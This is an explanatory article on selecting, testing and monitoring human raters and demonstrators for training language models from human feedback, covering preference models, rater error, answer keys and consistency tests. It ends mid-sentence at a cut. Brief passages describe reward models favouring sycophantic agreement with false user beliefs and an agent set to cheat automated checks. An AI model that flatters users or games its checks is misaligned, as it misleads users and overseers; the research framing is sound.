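# Choosing trustworthy demonstrators and raters for learning from human feedback

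## How AI systems learn from people, and why the people are hard to check

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on material that people supply for the purpose. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Demonstrators write the kind of answer a model should give, and raters read answers a model has produced and say which is better. Much of what developers want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation or tactful advice, can't be scored with a formula, but people can often recognise it.

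A model trained on human feedback learns the mistakes of its demonstrators and raters along with their skills, so a developer has to decide whom to hire and how far to trust them. The developer can check raters by comparing their judgments with correct ones, but for most language model tasks, the correct judgments also come from people.

### From demonstrations to rewards

Before involving demonstrators, a developer pretrains a model on a very large body of text by having it predict what comes next. The pretrained model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the sequence of further training on which later work builds. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting model InstructGPT. About 40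 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, provided the human feedback.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the demonstrator's words more probable on similar prompts, and the model learns errors as readily as anything else. Imitation has to come early because the later steps only strengthen things the model already does some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose search queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the same format check. Its reward stayed flat until fine-tuning taught it to write a usable query.

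Demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone there is no single right answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So OpenAI's contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair gives one preference label, which records which answer the rater thought better. The team used labels on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that raters would prefer.

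The last step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. No person reads these answers. Because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Without this penalty, training tends to produce odd, bad answers that score highly. Developers can then collect new labels on the improved model's answers and repeat the process. After this training, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model had learned mostly the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

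Developers now vary the sequence considerably. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. Some developers have an AI model do the rating, which is cheap but replaces the human raters' biases with the model's. Others don't use preference labels when a program can check the answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

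To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}.$$

If A scores 3.2 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 2.2, and the formula gives a 0.90 probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 0.50. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual labels most probable. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward model's ranking of answers to a prompt doesn't show that any of them is good.

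The formula reduces each answer to a single score, which cannot always represent real preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise labels alone are not enough to work out which kinds of rater produced them.

### Random error and shared error

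Now suppose raters make mistakes. Take a pair on which careful judges would choose A 90 per cent of the time, and let each rater, with probability $e$, record the opposite of the careful verdict. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$0.9(1-e) + 0.1e.$$

With $e = 0.2$ that is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. A reward model that fits these labels puts the two answers about 1.05 apart instead of 2.2. The gap shrinks more when the preference is clearer. If careful judges would be 99 per cent for A, the labels show about 79 per cent, not far from the 74 per cent for the first pair, and the gap in reward falls from 4.6 to 1.35.

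A still comes out ahead, and more labels make its lead clearer. A single rater picks B 26 per cent of the time, but if the errors are independent, a majority of eleven raters picks B only about 4 per cent of the time. More data does not remove the flattening from 0.90 to 0.74, but anyone who knows $e$ can recover the original value by computing $(0.74 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.9$.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this kind of correction into DPO. Under simplifying assumptions, their bound on the trained model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels and grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the error rate of the labels. For $e = 0.2$ the factor is 1.67, so keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors. For $e = 0.4$ it takes 25 times as many, and at $e = 0.5$ the labels carry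 no information. Their analysis assumes the error rate is known, and in practice they tune it by trial on held-out data. The difficulty with raters is that the developer doesn't know this rate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach a similarly hopeful result for a simplified model with independent noise. If every pair in a set of answers is compared once and each answer is scored by the share of comparisons it wins, the top-scoring answer gets closer to the best answer in the set as the set grows. But the gain from extra labels grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million improves the attainable result by about 40 per cent.

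All of this depends on the raters' errors being independent. Suppose B contains a fluently stated popular misconception, so each rater has only a 30 per cent chance of choosing A, although careful judges would still choose it 90 per cent of the time. A majority of eleven raters then chooses A about 8 per cent of the time, and a majority of a thousand almost never does. Each extra label makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Mistakes that raters make on the same items are called correlated errors, and they are the main reason that hiring more raters is a poor substitute for hiring better ones.

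Small errors that raters share can matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if distressing work pushed some raters towards comforting answers. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters whom such work has made 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. In a pair that would otherwise split evenly, that answer's share of the labels rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher than the alternative. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the odds more than triple at $\lambda = 0.1$.

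The pair also show how shared working conditions reduce the independent evidence a workforce supplies. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would supply about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among people who do this work. The distress effect itself is also a hypothesis.

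The evidence is stronger for one shared error, a preference for answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assume unlimited preference data, which removes random noise, and prove that the reward still favours agreement if raters' bias towards it is strong enough. Further training then makes agreement with false beliefs more common. They also scored answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts in which the user stated something false, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. This suggests that the problem is not only theoretical, though a model was instructed to write those answers, so the percentage describes the reward models better than it describes everyday chats.

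### Reliability and validity

A rater's reliability is how consistently and accurately the rater labels, which is $1 - e$, or 0.8, in the arithmetic above. A label's validity is whether it measures what the developer meant to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, take this distinction from the social sciences, where reliability means only that a measurement can be repeated.

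A rater can be consistent and still give the wrong labels. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater who always reads it as "informative" will give the same verdicts next month and pass any test of consistency. If the developer wanted supportive answers, those labels are still wrong. Adding raters who read the instructions in the same way doesn't help much. If all the raters on a panel always favour the more confident of two answers, they will agree perfectly, even when the confident answer is false.

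Teams rely heavily on agreement, which is how often two raters give the same label, because they can compute it without knowing the correct answers. Several of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they aimed for high agreement because they thought outsiders would not accept the data otherwise, even though they doubted that it showed their labels were right.

### The circularity

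To measure how often a rater is wrong, a developer needs an answer key, which is a set of items whose correct labels, often called gold labels, are already known. Someone has to write that key, and the developer can't know how far to trust it without measuring the writer's error rate, which takes another key. The developer also can't avoid the problem by writing a key for every item. As Harvey and colleagues remark, if correct labels were available for every item, there would be no need for raters.

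The usual compromise is to have better-qualified people label a small set of answers, then check the raters against those labels. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, trained raters scored answers on several qualities, and a separate, more expert team scored 210 of the same answers. The raters matched the experts 91 per cent of the time on average, which suggests they understood the guidelines well, though strictly it measures only how often the two groups gave the same label.

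A rater's rate of agreement with an answer key can be lower or higher than the rater's true accuracy. Suppose the rater and the key are each right on 90 per cent of two-way choices. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82 per cent of items, which understates the rater's accuracy. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every item and the rater looks perfect. The developer sees only the agreement rate, which depends on the rater's accuracy, the key's accuracy and the overlap between their errors.

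People can sometimes reject a wrong label without knowing the right one. For example, anyone can see that a photograph of a tree does not show a strawberry, even if they cannot name the species of tree. How often this kind of check is possible depends on the task.

### Who can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, by running code against tests or comparing a sum with its known result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only such checks in reinforcement learning, because a program could verify the answer to every prompt in that stage. This let them avoid using a reward model, which would have added noise.

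People are still needed to make sure that the program tests the right thing. In *SCALECUA* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate computers, expert reviewers looked over 160 cases and agreed with the automatic verdict on 82.5 per cent of them. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), expert annotators looked for automated verdicts that departed from what the check was supposed to test. The developers also set an agent to cheat the checks and threw out the tasks where it succeeded. Even when a program confirms that a result is correct, that doesn't show whether the explanation was clear or the advice wise.

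In other tasks, recognised experts can check the answer. A physician can assess a diagnosis and a lawyer can assess a contract, and if they disagree they can at least give reasons. But the same circularity then applies to the experts and to whatever made them recognised. Experts are also expensive. Most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed regarded them as the gold standard but could not afford to use them regularly.

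The remaining tasks are those where nobody available can check the answer. The work may be too long to read or too advanced for any available specialist to understand. The answer can still be right or wrong, but the developer cannot find out which. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses "unverifiable" only for matters of taste, where people's answers legitimately differ, and proves that no fixed checker can be right every time on those tasks. One piece of work can contain every kind of task. In a hospital's ten-year plan, a program can verify the arithmetic and a doctor can judge the treatment protocols, but nobody today can check the forecast of patient numbers for the tenth year.

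When no person can check a model's answers, developers can train it on signals from the model itself, such as its confidence or the answer it gives most often. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that long training on these signals can reinforce the majority's errors and make the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is correct. This is the same problem as shared error among human raters, except that the rater is a machine. The paper's remedy includes occasional expert audits and checks run by programs, so it still requires some tasks that a person or program can verify.

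Human raters keep labeling even when a task is beyond them. They are asked which answer is better, so they guess, perhaps choosing the more persuasive one. In the dataset, the guess looks exactly like a label from someone who knew the answer, and training on such guesses can make models better at persuading.

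## Deciding what a good answer is and who can recognise one

Before hiring raters, a developer has to decide what kind of question the raters will answer. Judging which of two answers is better can depend on facts, professional skill, or taste and values.

If a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, one answer is right, and anyone who can look it up reliably is a competent rater. When two raters disagree, at least one is wrong. If the user asks for a contract clause, several drafts may be acceptable, and it takes someone who knows contracts to spot one that will cause trouble. Two lawyers who disagree may have weighed the same risks differently, or one may have missed something, and a non-lawyer will struggle to tell which. If the user wants a poem for a friend's wedding, the best judges are the people who will hear it, and they may disagree only because they like different poems.

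Many requests mix facts, expert judgment and personal preference. Suppose a patient asks whether to have a knee operation. The complication rate is a fact, and deciding whether the patient is a suitable candidate takes a surgeon. But it is up to the patient whether skiing again is worth six weeks on crutches. If a surgeon gives the whole answer a single score, that score mixes expert judgment with the surgeon's own opinion of whether skiing is worth it.

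People seem to treat these qualities differently when asked about them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, about what they wanted from a language model. Qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100 for importance, and most people gave similar scores. Value alignment averaged 54, and answers varied widely.

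A standard reward model does not distinguish raters' mistakes from differences in taste. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward about 0.41 higher, whether the other 40 per cent misread a medical chart or have a different sense of humour.

### How a novice can choose between experts

For questions of fact and skill, developers need experts but often aren't experts themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another while remaining a novice. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and can apply them to new questions, and a novice as someone who has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and agreement from other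 experts. Each has a counterpart in hiring and checking raters.

A developer can ask raters to explain their verdicts and then assess their arguments. But many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise. He admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also look well informed. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Raters' written explanations have the same weakness, because a fluent rationale can accompany a bad label.

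To use agreement, a developer gives the same item to several raters. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule why their independence matters. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' believing it. The novice should multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

Suppose each expert is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. The first expert's opinion multiplies the odds by four, which takes a novice from 50 to 80 per cent confidence. If the second expert reaches the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again and confidence rises to 94 per cent. If the second expert copies the first, the odds don't change and confidence stays at 80 per cent. The same holds for a follower who copies only 40 per cent of the time, provided copying is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

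In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that agreement without independence adds no evidence, and argues that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can be informative, for example, when the follower is good at choosing whom to follow, because such a follower is more likely to agree with an expert who is right than with one who is wrong. But to count that agreement as evidence, the novice needs some reason to think the follower chooses well.

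Independence is hard to judge. Levy points out that scientists constantly rely on one another's results, often properly, and that the right amount of reliance varies by field. An outsider who sees a hundred specialists agree can't easily tell shared knowledge from herd behaviour. A developer whose raters all trained at similar schools has the same problem.

Specialists are usually recruited on the basis of credentials. Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore good evidence of expertise only if practitioners in the field know what they claim to know. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but much less demonstrated expertise.

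Interests are often easier for an outsider to check. A developer can ask who employs an expert and whether a rater's pay rewards speed. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Qualified people wrote both sets of reports. The difference is a good reason to ask who paid, though it doesn't prove that the sponsored reports were wrong, because companies may have chosen to fund work on their more promising drugs. Asking about funding is less useful when a whole field shares the same bias, because there may be no unbiased expert for comparison.

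Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. A developer can build one by testing raters against an answer key. A novice can sometimes tell which past answers were right without being an expert, because some claims that only an expert can assess today will be obvious to everyone later. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can check it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see whether the mechanic's repair worked. Where there are many possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Experts who pass such tests can then train others or vouch for them, which gives the novice reason to trust people they haven't checked directly.

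Track records help less when no later event shows whether an answer was good. A patient's recovery can show that a diagnosis was right, but nothing comparable shows whether an explanation was too brief or too detailed.

Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are appropriate, but argues that people can only use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A developer who knows which medical board to rely on can use its certificates to find good physicians, but a developer choosing between rival boards needs the expertise that the certificates were supposed to replace. Visible outcomes are the best way to solve this problem, so it makes sense to include some tasks with checkable results even when the real job has none.

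### When the rater has no settled view

So far this section has been about finding people who judge well. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether raters' labels are judgments at all, and sort responses into four kinds.

- A non-attitude is a response from someone with no view on the matter, who answers because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.
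- A constructed preference is a view the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different view.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater actually values, though it may still be weak or half-formed.

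They suggest excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that lead to constructed preferences, and repairing the process when it produces artifacts. In their view, only genuine preferences suit methods that try to represent different people's values.

The team proposes four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can show a rater the same item at different times, reword an item without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two answers, or compare the rater's scores on different items that involve the same value.

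Ghafouri and colleagues applied versions of these tests to two existing datasets. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had participants talk with 21 language models and score the answers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

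They report that 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For the median rater, the rates were 56.4 per cent in PRISM and 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms. They also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

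### How much of the inconsistency is real

One objection is that similar items are not identical, so a rater may have good reason to score them differently. This objection is strong for PRISM, where only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved essentially the same response. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do.

The overall rate for PRISM is also uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives it as 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs, apparently at the same similarity threshold. The larger count may include pairs of different models' answers to a single prompt. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opens with up to four answers, which can form six pairs, so there could be at most about 48,000 such pairs. If the count does include them, the 54.9 per cent mostly measures how much the models differed.

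The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but they can't show how often raters are inconsistent, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The way the scores were collected may also explain some of the inconsistency. Kirk and colleagues had participants score answers side by side using a slider with the numbers hidden, so the same greeting could look poor beside a livelier one and fine beside a duplicate. They acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to a person's scores, but it is hard to explain a jump from 10 to 100 by noise or comparison alone.

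The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged which pairs were equivalent. In four of these pairs, the researcher thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more personal details about schoolchildren. In about 106 observations from those four pairs, raters scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected, but these gaps are included as inconsistencies in the headline figure of 35.7 per cent.

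The three pairs judged equivalent provide a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of those observations and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. In one pair, two requests about tampering with a nuclear reactor had average scores of 80 and 65, so raters as a group found one of them worse. They may have been reacting to its wording or seen a difference that the researcher didn't. In another, two questions about finding weaknesses in software had almost equal averages, 48 and 49, yet 22 per cent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as unstable judgments would.

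### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters, either from everyone or from the more consistent half, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

According to their appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 changes, or 18.7 per cent. If so, it combines the effects of two opposite filters, and the effect of removing inconsistent raters is 11.3 per cent, which is still enough to matter when a developer relies on small panels.

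A more serious problem is that the filter's measure of inconsistency can penalise raters for noticing differences in severity. It divides the variance of a rater's scores on prompts that share a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores. It doesn't use repeated items or the seven similar pairs. A rater who gives five privacy prompts 90 points each therefore looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks much less so, even if the prompts really do range from harmless to dangerous. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to cover that whole range, and average ratings tended to rise with the intended level of harm, with a correlation of 0.59.

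Filtering for consistency also changes which opinions remain. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but the filter may instead favour people who treat everything on a sensitive theme as harmful. A minority who consider most of these prompts harmless would then lose much of their influence.

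The team checked whether inconsistency was related to age, education, politics and other traits, and found almost no connection among 97 raters. The filter is therefore less likely to remove a particular demographic group, but it could still remove people with minority views, who may not belong to any one group. The team did not establish whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Showing raters exactly the same item twice avoids most of these problems, because a rater with unusual opinions can still give the same answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

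### Keeping disagreement in the data

If raters are consistent but disagree about values, a majority vote discards information the developer may want. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM partly for this reason. They recorded who gave each rating, encouraged people to raise controversial subjects and gave no guidelines on what a good answer was.

The results depended heavily on who took part. The order of the top ten models varied a great deal between random samples of 100 participants. One model dropped seven places when the ranking included only participants in Asia, and another rose seven when it included only those in Africa. In the representative US sample, the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of winning when a participant saw it beside three others chosen at random.

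Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole US sample was slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

Some of the variation is probably noise, as the repeated greeting suggests. But Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their scores, which wouldn't happen if disagreement were purely random. Some of that gain could come from habits, such as using the top of the scale more often, which needn't reflect different values.

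Demographic traits were much less informative. Together with psychological measures, they explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Prompt content explained 27 per cent. The design limited how much traits could explain, since most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a developer can't assume that a demographically balanced panel covers the range of opinion.

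Jury learning is one way to use disagreement among raters without averaging it away. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item, and the developer explicitly chooses a jury, the mix of people whose predicted votes will count. This suits questions about what is offensive or funny, but even a perfectly representative jury could be wrong on factual questions, such as the correct dose of a drug.

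### When the instructions are vague

Raters with the same values can also disagree because nobody told them clearly what to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course rate answers to 720 prompts. Each person scored the answers one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. They judged "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

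When choosing between pairs, two raters gave the same verdict 59 per cent of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. Raters matched their own verdicts from the other format only 60 per cent of the time. Many mismatches involved a tie in one format, and self-agreement rises to 88 per cent if ties count as compatible with either choice. The items that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format, overlapping by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up than on the items themselves. With only two raters per item, however, chance alone would make the list of disputed items unstable. Dsouza and Kovatchev also didn't test clearer instructions, so their study can't show how much disagreement these would have removed.

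Commercial developers may leave similar gaps. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation for six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. All the developers wanted their models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but they rarely explained which goal should take priority when these conflict. If raters aren't told either, one may reward a frank answer that another marks down as hurtful, and their disagreement will look like a clash of values.

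A developer can test this by having raters judge the same items again with more specific instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity, letting raters say they are unsure, and interviewing some of them about how they understood the question. If disagreement falls sharply once everyone knows what "helpful" means, much of it probably came from confusion.

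Instructions can also create agreement by settling a question of values in advance. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer neutral answers on abortion, raters who follow them will agree, whatever they think of neutrality. Whoever wrote the guidelines has then made the choice, and Chalkidis found that it is often unclear from developers' documentation who sets a model's goals.

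## Recruiting, testing and monitoring raters

Developers need raters who can follow their instructions, so they usually give applicants a qualifying test and some training before the real work begins. During the work, they can insert questions with known answers, repeat earlier items, have a second person audit some of the labels, and remove raters who do badly. Except for repeating items, these checks compare a rater's labels with someone else's, so a rater who labels an item correctly can be marked wrong if the comparison label is mistaken.

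### Finding applicants

OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would spot harmful answers and understand what different groups find offensive. They could not hire by demographic group for legal reasons, so they asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

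Anthropic tested its raters less in its early work. According to Chalkidis, it recruited mainly experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept those who did the most work. It did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

Developers have published much less since then. In documents up to August 2025, Chalkidis found nothing from OpenAI about hiring or screening raters for GPT-4 or later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, and listed the kinds of tasks the workers do. Google said it sought a diverse mix of people for some projects but described no screening.

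Cox's investigation for the news site 404 Media, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. IBTimes Australia's account of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, adds that reviewers summarise what the user wanted and score several possible replies from one to seven. They look for flattery, excess emojis and stock AI phrasing. They flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, so a high score from them is not evidence that a reply is true.

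For specialist work, developers use marketplaces such as Mercor. The company hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Applicants for one of its general research jobs, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Mercor also checks contractors' identity, credentials and criminal history.

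According to the news site Bianet, Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. The acceptance rate depends on how many people apply, and Mercor pays a $250 bonus for referrals, so the rate shows little about how well the successful applicants judge. Bianet also reports that the AI interviewers analyse speech patterns as well as technical depth, so Goldman's worry about well-coached witnesses also applies. The paid assessment could be better evidence because applicants do a sample of the work, but how much better depends on the assessment's length and on who wrote the correct answers.

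### The qualification test

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT is still one of the few that a major developer has described in detail. Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria.

- Applicants flagged prompts and answers that were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers compared these flags with their own.
- Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
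- Applicants wrote replies to sensitive prompts that called for tact. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
- Applicants said which groups' sensitive topics they could identify.

OpenAI's researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 on the written replies, then chose subjectively from anonymised results. They scored applicants against their own judgment, so a high score showed that an applicant judged much as they did, which is useful if the researchers are right.

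Even 75 per cent may have been a demanding standard. In earlier work on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, but a researcher might well have failed the test if a colleague had marked it.

Any cutoff also lets some weak raters through by luck. Suppose a test has 40 questions and applicants need 30 correct to reach 75 per cent. If an applicant would match the key on a share $a$ of all possible questions, the chance of passing is

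$$\sum_{k=30}^{40} \binom{40}{k} a^k (1-a)^{40-k}.$$

An applicant whose true agreement is 70 per cent has a 30.9 per cent chance of passing, and one whose true agreement is 80 per cent has a 16.1 per cent chance of failing. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 150, these chances fall to 7.0 and 3.4 per cent.

If half the applicants are 70 per cent accurate and half are 80 per cent accurate, about 27 per cent of those who pass the short test are from the weaker half. The longer test reduces this to about 7 per cent, but at two minutes a question, its 200 questions take nearly seven hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost more than $330 per applicant.

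Retakes undo much of the benefit. Mercor gives applicants three attempts at its AI interview. If a developer allowed three attempts at a 40-question test, with new questions each time, and kept the best score, the applicant at 70 per cent would have a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once.

### When the answer key is wrong

A longer test doesn't help with mistakes in the key. Suppose the key is right on 80 per cent of two-way choices and a rater, whose mistakes are independent of the key's, is right on 90 per cent. The rater's expected score is

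$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

A rater who makes exactly the same mistakes as the answer key scores 100 per cent, despite being right only 80 per cent of the time. With a cutoff of 75 per cent, this rater is certain to pass, while the more accurate rater passes a 40-question test only about half the time. On a 200-question test, the more accurate rater's chance of passing falls to about 40 per cent, because luck is less likely to raise the score to the cutoff on a longer test.

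The earlier correction for a known error rate would turn the 74 per cent back into 90, but the developer usually doesn't know how accurate the key is or whether the rater's mistakes are independent of the key's. For the rater who shares the key's mistakes, the same correction would give an accuracy of 133 per cent.

It helps to have several people write the answer key independently and to recheck any question that otherwise strong applicants keep getting wrong. Discarding every disputed question leaves a cleaner key but is riskier, because the remaining questions tend to be easy, and a rater who does well on them may still struggle with the hard cases that make up much of the real work.

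### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers also measure how often raters agree with one another. The raters Ouyang and colleagues selected for InstructGPT agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. To judge the finished models, they hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test. These held-out raters contributed no training data and agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.

The held-out raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another more often than the selected raters did. Neither agreement rate shows which group judged better, because raters chosen for their sensitivity may notice more problems and weigh them differently, and the two groups may also have judged different material. The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the selected raters, which suggests that the model had not simply learned the quirks of the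 people who trained it.

Percentage agreement can also be high by chance. Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 answers into acceptable and harmful, with these results.

| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 80 | 10 |
| Rater A: harmful | 10 | 0 |

The two raters each label 90 per cent of the answers acceptable and the rest harmful. They agree on 80 per cent of the answers, but never agree that an answer is harmful. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82 per cent.

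Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

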